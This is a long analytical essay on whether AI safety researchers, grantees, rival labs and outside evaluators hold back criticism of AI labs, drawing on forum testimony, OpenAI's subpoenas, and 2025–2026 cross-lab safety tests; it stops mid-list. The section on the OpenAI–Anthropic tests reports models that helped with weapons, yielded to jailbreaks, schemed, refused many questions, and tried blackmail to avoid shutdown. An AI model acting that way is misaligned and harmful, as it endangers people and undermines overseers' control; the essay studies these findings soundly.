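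When researchers who want lab jobs hold back criticism, the criticism that remains could be easier to dismiss. Suppose 100 researchers notice the same flaw in a safety claim, and 80 of them would like a lab job. If 10% of those 80 speak up, and 75% of the other 20 do, the public hears from 8 people who want a lab job and 15 who don't. About two thirds of the critics come from a fifth of the researchers who saw the flaw. The lab could accurately say that most of its critics don't want to work there, and readers might wrongly infer that everyone else was satisfied with the claim.

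Akash also pointed out that a very large share of the field's money came from the labs and from Open Philanthropy. He thought that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, mostly backed strategies that suited the labs. When funding became scarcer, he noticed that people talked differently about the labs and Open Philanthropy.

Akash argued that people in the field got jobs and status for having "good judgment", which is so subjective that they became afraid to disagree with the strategies that labs and Open Philanthropy favoured. Effective altruists called some of the more outspoken groups "unilateralist", "not serious" or "untrustworthy". Akash accepted that many of these doubts were genuine, but thought people exaggerated them when a group openly criticised labs. If he was right, a critic could lose the goodwill of people she had never criticised, through indirect reciprocity.

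Akash added that he became much better at evaluating and criticising labs after spending more time in London and Washington, among people with weaker ties to the labs. This may not be evidence of muting, because moving away may have changed what he thought and not just what he was willing to publish. If so, people in the San Francisco Bay Area may be quiet because they agree with each other. He also said that if he had lived in London or Washington first, moving to the Bay Area might have had a similar effect in reverse.

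### Where a fellow critic disagreed

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the people Akash praised for criticising labs openly, disagreed with parts of this. He had built AI Lab Watch, a website that scores labs on their safety practices. He was fairly sure Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the labs. Senior people in AI safety had responded very positively to his scorecard, though he noted that people who disliked it might not have told him. He also said that criticism isn't automatically good. It has to be accurate and should cover what labs do well. He preferred to call the work "evaluation".

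But Stein-Perlman accepted what Akash said about the labs' soft power and some of what he said about jobs. He wrote that people often don't criticise labs publicly because they worry about the effects on themselves, their organisation or people associated with them. This is better evidence than the same statement from Akash, because Stein-Perlman was arguing the other side.

Akash replied that a scorecard was fairly safe criticism because it didn't threaten the labs' interests much, least of all those of Anthropic, which was in first place. He thought effective altruists welcomed detailed ratings in ten categories more than a challenge to the whole idea of letting labs write their own safety frameworks. He also thought criticising labs had become less taboo over the previous year. If he was right about which criticism people welcome, counting critical posts would understate muting, because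 researchers could criticise details freely while keeping their largest objections to themselves.

Neither named anyone a lab had refused to hire for criticising it. Fear alone can keep people quiet, as in the model by Daymude and colleagues. But the labs might forgive critics more readily than job-seekers expect.

Researchers may also have more choice of employer than Akash's argument implies. A reader commenting on an article in the newsletter Transformer pointed out that AI safety research now happens at labs, government institutes, startups, nonprofits and universities. That would make falling out with one lab less damaging. But another reader wrote that researchers who can't fund themselves have to fit their plans to what funders will support. This could reduce criticism even if no one tones down what they write, because a researcher who expects no funding for a critical project may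 never start it.

### What grantees fear from funders

A researcher who lives on grants may not want anything from a lab, so her funding would mute her criticism of labs only if she believed the funder would mind it. Open Philanthropy had some connections to AI companies, so that belief isn't far-fetched. One commenter on LessWrong had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign for AI safety policies because it feared harming Anthropic. But this is hearsay, and the commenter was still asking others for specific examples.

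Open Philanthropy's staff said they wanted more criticism of AI companies. lukeprog (2024), a grantmaker there, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions. Several grantees regularly criticised the companies in official communications, as did many of the grantees' senior employees, but he thought "this happens too infrequently". If grantees believed him, their hopes of another grant should have made them more willing to criticise the companies.

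Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that grantees also had to think about Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its harshest critics but that Good Ventures was much less willing. Public criticism of Good Ventures or its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz could therefore affect whether a grant went through. This would discourage criticism of the funder, though not necessarily of a lab.

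The two also disagreed about how much grantees depended on Good Ventures. Habryka thought it provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog said this was false, including for his own AI governance and policy team. Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but conceded that it could be substantially lower in AI governance.

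One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum found funders intimidating despite having done some grantmaking and knowing many of them personally. The writer said effective altruism had only a few funders, with similar opinions, so upsetting one could "feel like a lifetime ban" from almost all senior positions. A commenter had spoken to many people who privately doubted longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority, and who had decided it wasn't smart to say so. But an academic who writes a blog attacking effective altruist ideas said his criticism regularly got him invited to the movement's events. He had been frightened at times, but found effective altruists more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to.

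Most of this evidence concerns criticism of funders and their philosophy, so it supports the argument about safety claims only indirectly. It also suggests why fear could outlast any actual punishment. Open Philanthropy declined most of the proposals it saw, and lukeprog said that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. A critic who fails to get a grant may blame her criticism when the real reason was a weak proposal, and her friends may wrongly conclude that criticism is punished. But a funder could also punish her for the criticism without anyone being able to prove it.

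*Criticism thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited complaints about Open Philanthropy because the forum seemed to have few specific ones. This could mean that forum users were satisfied, or that they were afraid to complain where the funder would see it.

People in AI safety may also tone down their doubts about AI risk. In the discussion with lukeprog, one commenter said that people who secretly think the risk of AI killing everyone is nonsense often call it "hard to predict" among effective altruists. Another replied that sceptics might soften their views inside the movement while believers soften theirs outside it. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards scepticism, said that he had met little censorship but that people had largely ignored his arguments. In the critic's rule, this seems to be a case where the private benefit of speaking, b, was small, rather than one where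 the expected loss was large.

### Grantees who criticised labs anyway

The forum user Michael Dickens asked lukeprog for examples of grantees who criticised labs in their official communications. In January 2025 lukeprog posted 32 links that a colleague had collected, which he called a "convenience sample" of criticism by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Twenty-nine were to posts on X. The other three were to an essay about Anthropic's research, an open letter signed by several grantees, and a 2024 scorecard for which several grantees had graded labs.

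Habryka questioned two of the names, Kelsey Piper and Eric Neyman. Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, so lukeprog withdrew Piper and her colleague Sigal Samuel and offered a similar post by a grantee, Matt Reardon. Neyman was of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had once avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest. His name stayed on the list because Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and said it would fund it again.

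The corrected list shows that some people who depend on Open Philanthropy do criticise labs. It can't show how often they do, because nobody counted the grantees who had objections and said nothing. Most of the links are to personal posts, whereas Dickens had asked about official communications. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, wrote six of the 27 original X posts that remain.

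Most of the 27 posts come from two short periods, according to the publication times encoded in their X web addresses. Thirteen date from the three weeks between 17 May and 6 June 2024, when a well-known safety researcher resigned from OpenAI and attacked its priorities, and the press revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise not to criticise it. Eight more date from the week of 25 September to 1 October. Critics may have felt safer once others had spoken, but the clustering could also arise because news gives people something to criticise, or because lukeprog's colleague looked mainly at well-known controversies.

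Many of the open critics Akash named had little to lose with the labs they criticised, as the critic's rule predicts. Several were organisations known for opposing the labs' strategy, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Others were people who had just left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. But publicly criticising one lab may not hurt an applicant's chances at another. Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a "backseat" to new products, and Anthropic hired him the same month.

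### Contracts and subpoenas

Labs can also quiet critics by legal means. In 2024 many employees leaving OpenAI signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell their shares, TIME reported that June. Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he was giving up millions of dollars. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back shares from former employees who criticised it.

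William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had signed the agreement. OpenAI told him it didn't intend to enforce it, but he thought he might still lose access to shares worth millions if he gave TIME an interview, which he did anyway. Because he still needed something from OpenAI after the legal threat had receded, his position was closer to that of a researcher who mutes criticism to protect a collaboration. He and Kokotajlo also said that broad confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI's reversal didn't cancel, made it risky for lab employees to speak publicly.

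These agreements make older evidence about lab employees hard to interpret. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published in March 2024, two months before the Vox story, described a report commissioned by the US government. The report found that workers at leading labs had significant concerns about the safety of their work, and one of its authors called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". These workers apparently said things in private that few of them said in public. But contracts, loyalty and hopes of promotion could each have kept them quiet, and we can't tell from the report how much each contributed.

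In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional company. At least seven had received them by October, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its critics. It demanded that The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and an income below $75,000 the year before, say who funded it, when and how much, and hand over its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance, which included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

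Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit, was at home having dinner when he received a subpoena from OpenAI for Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on. Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025) reported that Calvin called OpenAI's tactics intimidation, while Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played them down as routine fact-finding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said Encode had taken Musk's side early in his dispute with OpenAI, and that OpenAI wanted to uncover possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

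Kwon's explanation could justify asking about Musk's money, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a state law. A judge in the case had already said in August that the court was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek, after seeing how much the company wanted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

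Legal pressure adds a cost to the critic's rule that doesn't depend on any relationship. If L is the legal cost she expects, she should speak if

b ≥ q·v·δ/(1 − δ) + L

An outsider wants nothing from the lab, so v is zero. But if b is 5 and she sees a one-in-ten chance of a subpoena that would mean a loss of 60, her expected loss L is 6. That is more than b, so she stays quiet. The risk of a subpoena can therefore silence outsiders who would otherwise make the criticisms that muted critics withhold.

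The subpoenas don't seem to have silenced the groups that received them. Encode's lawyers worked for free, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project learned that he didn't have to hand over everything OpenAI asked for. But when he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said the dispute was the reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told Field. Researchers wouldn't be able to detect a group that heard this and decided never to criticise OpenAI.

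In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Calvin was still commenting publicly on AI companies that month. In TIME's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, he criticised Musk's own AI company, xAI, which slightly weakens the theory that Encode was working for Musk. California has given some lab employees legal protection as whistleblowers.

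### Scorecards that need no permission

Anyone can grade a lab on what it publishes, as outside experts do for the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. In the latest edition (July 2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

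Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader range of tests and its work with external testers, but gave it only a C overall. The institute was one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, which might have led it to grade the company leniently out of fear or harshly out of revenge. The grades show no obvious sign of either, though they can't prove that the reviewers were candid.

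The AI Safety Index supplies some of the criticism that researchers withhold. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, notes that the index's reviewers rely on public data and information from the companies, so they still depend a little on the labs' cooperation. They can catch a lab breaking a public promise, but would struggle to find a flaw in evidence that the lab had redacted, such as the material on automated research that Anthropic showed to METR.

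### The case for criticising in private

Many people in AI safety say they criticise labs privately because it works better. *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a LessWrong post, urged researchers inside labs to speak out against the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. One commenter disputed the premise that a ban was the best thing to push for, saying it was politically unrealistic and that publicly supporting other policies would achieve more. Someone with this view may stay quiet about a ban simply because she doesn't want to campaign for one.

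A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how he decided what to say in public. He said media work was a small part of his impact, and he thought he did more good through research and by persuading particular colleagues to adopt safer methods. He said an employee who used podcasts to attack the industry would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might be fired for continuing without it. He also worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers". OpenAI had already lost several waves of safety staff and been through what many people saw as an attempted coup, and he was sure that other labs' leaders had noticed.

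He called dealing with a company's press office "a repeated game". He said only things he believed, but he avoided some subjects and was careful with the more provocative points. He advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company wasn't fully speaking her mind. This is unusually direct evidence of muting, since he described his own behaviour and gave future dealings as a reason for it. But he was an employee, and an outside researcher who hopes for a job may behave differently. He may also be right that holding back is worthwhile, but even when it is a sensible choice for the critic, it can leave the public with less information.

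His main opponent in the discussion thought the harm to the public was much greater, because listeners who hear lab researchers cheerfully discussing technical ideas may conclude that the scientists have the problem under control. A former OpenAI researcher who came to agree described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he worked there. For a time he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. The critic's rule can't easily explain this fear, since the researcher had little to lose, so some of what looks like careful calculation may just be habit.

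People who defend private criticism also appeal to trust. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for the right to warn the public about risks. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work there depended on colleagues keeping each other's confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reported. If employees expect their doubts to end up in a newspaper, they may stop sharing them even internally. But in October 2025 Achiam himself criticised OpenAI's subpoenas on X, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", so he had evidently decided that some objections belonged in public.

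lukeprog argued that most concrete policy progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. His examples included the labs' safety frameworks and export controls on computer chips. Habryka guessed, without much confidence, that these efforts had done more harm than good. He thought the safety frameworks had delayed regulation that wouldn't depend on the labs, and that export controls had contributed to an arms race with China. Both thought a lack of political will was delaying serious action, and Habryka added that work done in private can't create it.

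To show that private criticism changed a lab's conduct, an insider would need a record of her objection from before the change and a decision-maker's account of why the lab changed. Hardest of all, she would need some reason to think the lab wouldn't have changed anyway. If she raised ten objections and the lab acted on three, it might have made two of those changes without her, because a competitor had made them or a new law was coming. Her criticism would then have caused only one change, though she may sincerely believe it caused three. Labs have the emails and meeting notes that could settle this, but outsiders generally don't have access to them.

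The effect of public criticism is sometimes easier to trace. OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' shares soon after Vox wrote about it. Any private objections from employees before then hadn't got the policy withdrawn. One case can't show that publicity usually works better, and a threat to people's money is much easier for a journalist to explain than a weak safety test. Still, none of the defenders of private criticism gave an example as easy to check.

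### How to measure the muting

This testimony is good evidence that some people in AI safety are afraid to criticise labs and funders, but weaker evidence that they publish less as a result. It gives almost no indication of how much less. The most useful witnesses described their own restraint, as the DeepMind researcher did, or conceded a point to the other side, as Stein-Perlman did. Akash and Habryka mostly described other people's motives, and as outspoken critics they may not be the best judges of why others stay silent.

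Nobody seems to have published survey figures on how much AI safety researchers hold back about labs. *“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026) invited junior staff at AI safety organisations to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about what they withhold from senior colleagues and why, so even good results would provide little evidence about public criticism of labs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews with 17 experts because many of the field's opinions exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". The interviews show that researchers can collect such opinions, but they didn't compare them with what the same people would publish.

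A better study would ask each researcher to assess four real safety claims, two from a lab she hopes to work with and two from a lab she doesn't. For each lab, chance would decide which assessment she writes anonymously and which appears under her name. The study would then count the serious faults she lists. Suppose the averages came out like this:

| | Anonymous | Signed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
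| Lab she hopes to work with | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Other lab | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Researchers list one fewer fault when they sign an assessment of the lab they don't hope to join than when they assess it anonymously, perhaps because they can't prove the fault. They list two fewer for the lab they hope to join, and the difference of one fault is the estimate of how much expected collaboration mutes criticism. Simply admiring a lab wouldn't affect the estimate, because a researcher who admires it would list fewer faults even anonymously.

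The field may be too small for this study. If the estimate varied between researchers with a standard deviation of two faults, the study would need about 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average muting of half a fault. The organisers would also have to publish the signed assessments, since researchers have no reason to hold back if the lab will never read them. The most frightened researchers might refuse to take part, which would make muting look smaller than it is. Some participants might soften their public criticism out of loyalty to the lab rather than hope of a job there. The organisers could test for this by repeating the study after the lab had filled its vacancies, when researchers it had turned down would have less to gain from restraint. However, disappointment might make some of them harsher.

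Changes in funding could provide evidence, without an experiment, of whether grantees withhold criticism. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas of work that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. If grantees had been holding back criticism, those who lost their funding should have become more critical of Good Ventures afterwards than those who kept it. Researchers could check this in existing blog posts and reports. They would have to allow for resentment, and for the possibility that groups looking for a new funder would be just as careful not to offend potential funders.

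## AI companies judging each other's safety

Rival AI labs have the expertise to find faults in each other's safety claims, don't rely on each other for grants or wages, and might win customers by publishing what they find. But a lab that publicly criticizes a competitor can expect criticism in return, and some labs have another reason to hold back because they want to work together.

### Why rivals might hold back

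Mutual forbearance means that rivals hold back from attacking each other because each could retaliate. Economists use the idea to explain why firms that meet in several markets sometimes compete less aggressively. For example, if an airline cuts fares on a competitor's best route, the competitor may respond by cutting fares on the airline's best route.

In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked out when competing with each other in more markets helps firms keep prices high. It makes no difference if the firms and markets are all alike and the cost of each unit doesn't change with output. A firm that planned to undercut its rivals would do so in every market at once, so its gain would grow as fast as its punishment. Extra markets help when firms can easily keep prices high in one market but struggle to in another, because the threat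 of losing high prices in the first can deter undercutting in the second.

Suppose a lab would gain 15 in customers and publicity by attacking a rival's safety claim, but would lose the rival's silence about the first lab's faults, which is worth 10. The lab attacks. Now suppose the two labs also have a joint testing project. A lab could gain 20 by misusing its access to copy the rival's methods, but it would lose a project worth 30, so it doesn't. If the rival would respond to either offence by both attacking and ending the project, a lab that did both would gain 35 and lose 40. The project now deters each lab from criticizing the other, even though criticism was worthwhile before.

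If expected collaboration mutes criticism, labs with more joint projects should criticise each other less. A lab has much less reason to hold back from criticising a rival that shares no projects with it and already attacks it at every opportunity, because it has no goodwill or restraint from that rival to lose.

### The tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and released the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab used its in-house tests and relaxed some safeguards around its own models so that the other could finish testing.

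OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following their developers' instructions when users tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. In a test of whether models invent facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. Opus 4 did relatively badly on tests of scheming when allowed to reason before answering.

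According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Often the user had to do little more than ask. But Anthropic judged that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects. All the models, including Anthropic's, would try blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave them a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

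The two labs don't appear to have agreed to find nothing, but their wording is gentler than their results. After describing models that helped with biological weapons, Anthropic said it was "somewhat concerned" about misuse and about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that Claude "performed less well" on jailbreaks, thanked Anthropic's researchers, and warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions.

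Some of this caution was justified. OpenAI had taken one set of prompts from attacks on its own models, which probably tilted the comparison in Claude's favour. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's advice to developers, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had also relied heavily on Claude to score the answers. A lab trying to embarrass its competitor could have kept quiet about these problems. Anthropic's mild overall verdict covered its own models too, so it wasn't simply a favour to OpenAI.

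The labs also made the exercise fairly safe for each other. They tested only released models, and before they published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said improved on several of the faults. OpenAI's report mentions this in its first paragraph. The report also discusses Anthropic's findings, so OpenAI must have seen at least some of them before publishing.

Neither lab was really judging the other's safety claims. OpenAI said it was exploring what models might try to do, not estimating how likely they were to do it in the real world. Anthropic released its test materials, so outsiders could repeat some of the work. Neither lab had to give an overall verdict, such as whether the other's safeguards were good enough for release. Stock analysts were too generous in verdicts of that kind.

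The individual findings seem largely candid, but the summaries may be a little lenient. Outsiders can't see which tests either lab considered and dropped, what the first drafts contained, or what the researchers told each other privately. They also don't know what each lab would have written if it hadn't wanted to work with the other again.

The labs could retaliate. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety tests and involved a different team at OpenAI. The two companies still published their results, which counts somewhat against the idea that they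 would do anything to avoid conflict, but the cutoff also reminded both that access can end suddenly.

### The deal that nearly followed

In 2026 the two labs came close to a more formal arrangement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. Their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each lab would get access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through the programming interface that customers use, and would promise not to keep the other's data. These terms come from a Chinese news summary of the report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

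OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's AI, then dropped it for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests that a tester would learn the weaknesses of its rival's model and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. These risks seem to explain refusing to share an unreleased model better than they explain abandoning this deal, because any paying customer can already question a released model. But the tests might have needed looser safeguards than customers get, as the 2025 tests did.

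Ehsan's other explanation is legal. If a rival warns a lab about a fault in its model and the lab sells it anyway, the warning becomes written evidence that the lab knew. A lab might reasonably prefer not to receive it. The collapse would also make sense if the labs had agreed not to write embarrassing reports about each other, if they were short of staff, or if they disagreed over a clause in the contract. No public evidence favours one explanation over the others.

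Although the deal failed, the two labs were seriously considering more work together within about a year of publicly judging each other's safety. So the first premise of the argument that expected collaboration mutes criticism held for these two labs.

OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that by mid-September the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had also been discussing a standards body for the industry. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they later planned to launch one without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

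Lehane said the three companies didn't need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate on safety, though two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about certain risks. Antitrust law is relevant because regular contact can help competitors go easy on each other as well as share warnings. Ehsan worries that two dominant labs certifying each other could make it harder for new competitors to enter the market while making no one much safer.

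Members of the standards body would also have something to lose if they fell out with each other. If mutual forbearance is important, they can be expected to dispute each other's safety claims less often once the body is running, but to criticise outside labs as freely as before. The comparison with outside labs matters because members might also criticise each other less if their safety practices improved.

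### The attack on xAI

In July 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models, researchers at both companies publicly criticized Elon Musk's xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Days before the release, xAI's chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", TechCrunch reported. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish a safety report "reckless". He admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases, but said they at least made some effort to test their models beforehand and document the results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though xAI had not published the results.

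This is what mutual forbearance predicts. xAI had no part in the joint tests and didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Musk was already suing OpenAI and insulting its chief executive, so OpenAI had little of his goodwill to lose. In the same summer, researchers at Anthropic called one competitor reckless but used much milder language about another, saying they were "somewhat concerned" about models that had helped simulated terrorists.

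But xAI may have received harsher criticism because it had behaved worse. It had published no safety report, which anyone could confirm without access to the model. The critics were also individuals posting on social media, where people write more bluntly than in a joint research project. A better test would be how the critics responded to a similar lapse by a lab with closer ties to them. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. If Anthropic's researchers objected much less to this than to Grok 4, even after allowing for differences in the models' capabilities and behavior, that would be evidence that they were holding back.

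Barak's post suggests another reason for rivals to stay quiet. He said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. He may have feared that readers would dismiss his criticism as marketing, much as the honest adviser in Morris's model worries about his reputation. That fear would make Barak hesitate to criticize even a company he never expected to deal with.

### Public disputes in 2026

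Ough (2026) observed in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the leaders of the big labs still rarely praised each other. This is a problem for any theory that they are all too polite to criticize each other. However, many of their public disputes over safety were with companies outside this group.

That July, OpenAI and Anthropic both criticised open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios described the dispute in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. He may well be right, but both companies mainly sell access to closed models and stood to gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones. The Trump adviser David Sacks was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which established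 companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

At a conference in September, Musk said OpenAI and Anthropic should let competitors test their models instead of assessing the models themselves, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He also mocked their staff for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. He was questioning whether labs can be trusted to judge themselves, rather than disputing a particular safety claim.

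Musk and OpenAI had just spent two years in court, so mutual forbearance would predict his attack on OpenAI. It explains his attack on Anthropic less well. Days earlier, he had publicly agreed with Amodei that AI carried serious risks and said he was willing to meet with Amodei. Evidently, he either didn't think a meeting was worth staying silent for or didn't expect Amodei to cancel it.

Labs can also criticise each other through research. Anthropic (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese labs, along with at least six of its own, in simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour. If a lab can publish such comparisons while planning a standards body with two of the companies it tested, any restraint between them is far from complete.

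### When rivals are too harsh

A lab can gain from either exaggerating a competitor's faults or ignoring them. Similarly, bank analysts were harsh about competitors of their banks' clients but generous to other banks that might invite their employers into a syndicate.

In the earlier example, 30% of safety claims have a serious flaw, and a critic who examines a flawed claim notices the flaw 80% of the time. A lenient rival reports only a quarter of the flaws it notices and never raises a false alarm. A hostile rival reports every flaw it notices but also attacks 30% of the sound claims.

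| Type of critic | Chance of a flaw after criticism | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 100% | 7.9% |
| Forbearing rival | 100% | 25.5% |
| Hostile rival | 53% | 10.9% |

A hostile rival's silence about a safety claim is almost as reassuring as a candid critic's, and more reassuring than silence from a rival that tends to hold back criticism. But a hostile rival's attacks are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. To judge a safety claim by a rival's response, readers need to know which kind of rival it is, and the same lab may hold back criticism of its partners while being hostile to everyone else.

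False alarms do less damage if people can check them. People could check the complaint about xAI's missing system card, but they can't easily check a competitor's opinion that a lab's safeguards are inadequate, especially if the evidence is confidential.

This is a problem for Musk's proposal that rival labs review each other's models, which he had already outlined in July, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. If competitors tested every model before its release, a lab could delay a rival's launch by raising a doubtful alarm, and the rival would soon get the chance to do the same. Both might become more careful about the evidence, or they might start routinely approving each other's models.

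Even a hostile rival has reason to avoid criticizing faults it shares. A lab that attacks a competitor for relying on an internal staff survey, or for redacting evidence, invites questions about its own reports. Competition may therefore expose a lab that falls behind the others but leave their common weaknesses largely unchallenged.

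## Outside evaluators who need to be invited back

An outside evaluator has no model of its own to sell, so it can criticize a weakness that all the labs share without embarrassing itself. But it can examine only what a lab shows it, and it usually hopes to be invited back to evaluate the next model.

### What evaluators need from a lab

Anyone with a paid account can test a released model, for instance by giving it hacking tasks and recording how many it completes. Evaluators need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off, and to read the confidential evidence behind a safety claim.

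An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the lab. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They wanted to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, so they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

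Besides access, an evaluator needs permission to publish what it has learned, and sometimes payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for this work, but it did accept free tokens, the units of text labs use to bill for their models, and used them mostly for data analysis. SE Gyges objects that tokens are the labs' main product and worth a lot of money, so an evaluator that accepts them isn't financially independent. That is a fair point about appearances, but METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

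Donors can replace a lab's money but not the access it gives evaluators. METR plans to spend the $71 million on risk assessments and on evaluating monitoring systems, among other things, and it can't do much of that without the labs' cooperation. A contract can settle access, publication and payment before the work starts, but the lab has usually seen the report by the time it decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

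### What the labs promised and what they negotiated

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like its employees have. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

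SE Gyges attacked the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of supervision, but Anthropic could remove METR whenever it liked, and METR's staff would know this. METR had also told the press that it had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. A small team may overlook serious faults, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had missed them or was muting its criticism.

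On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with over 100 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, people from METR and Transluce. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions:

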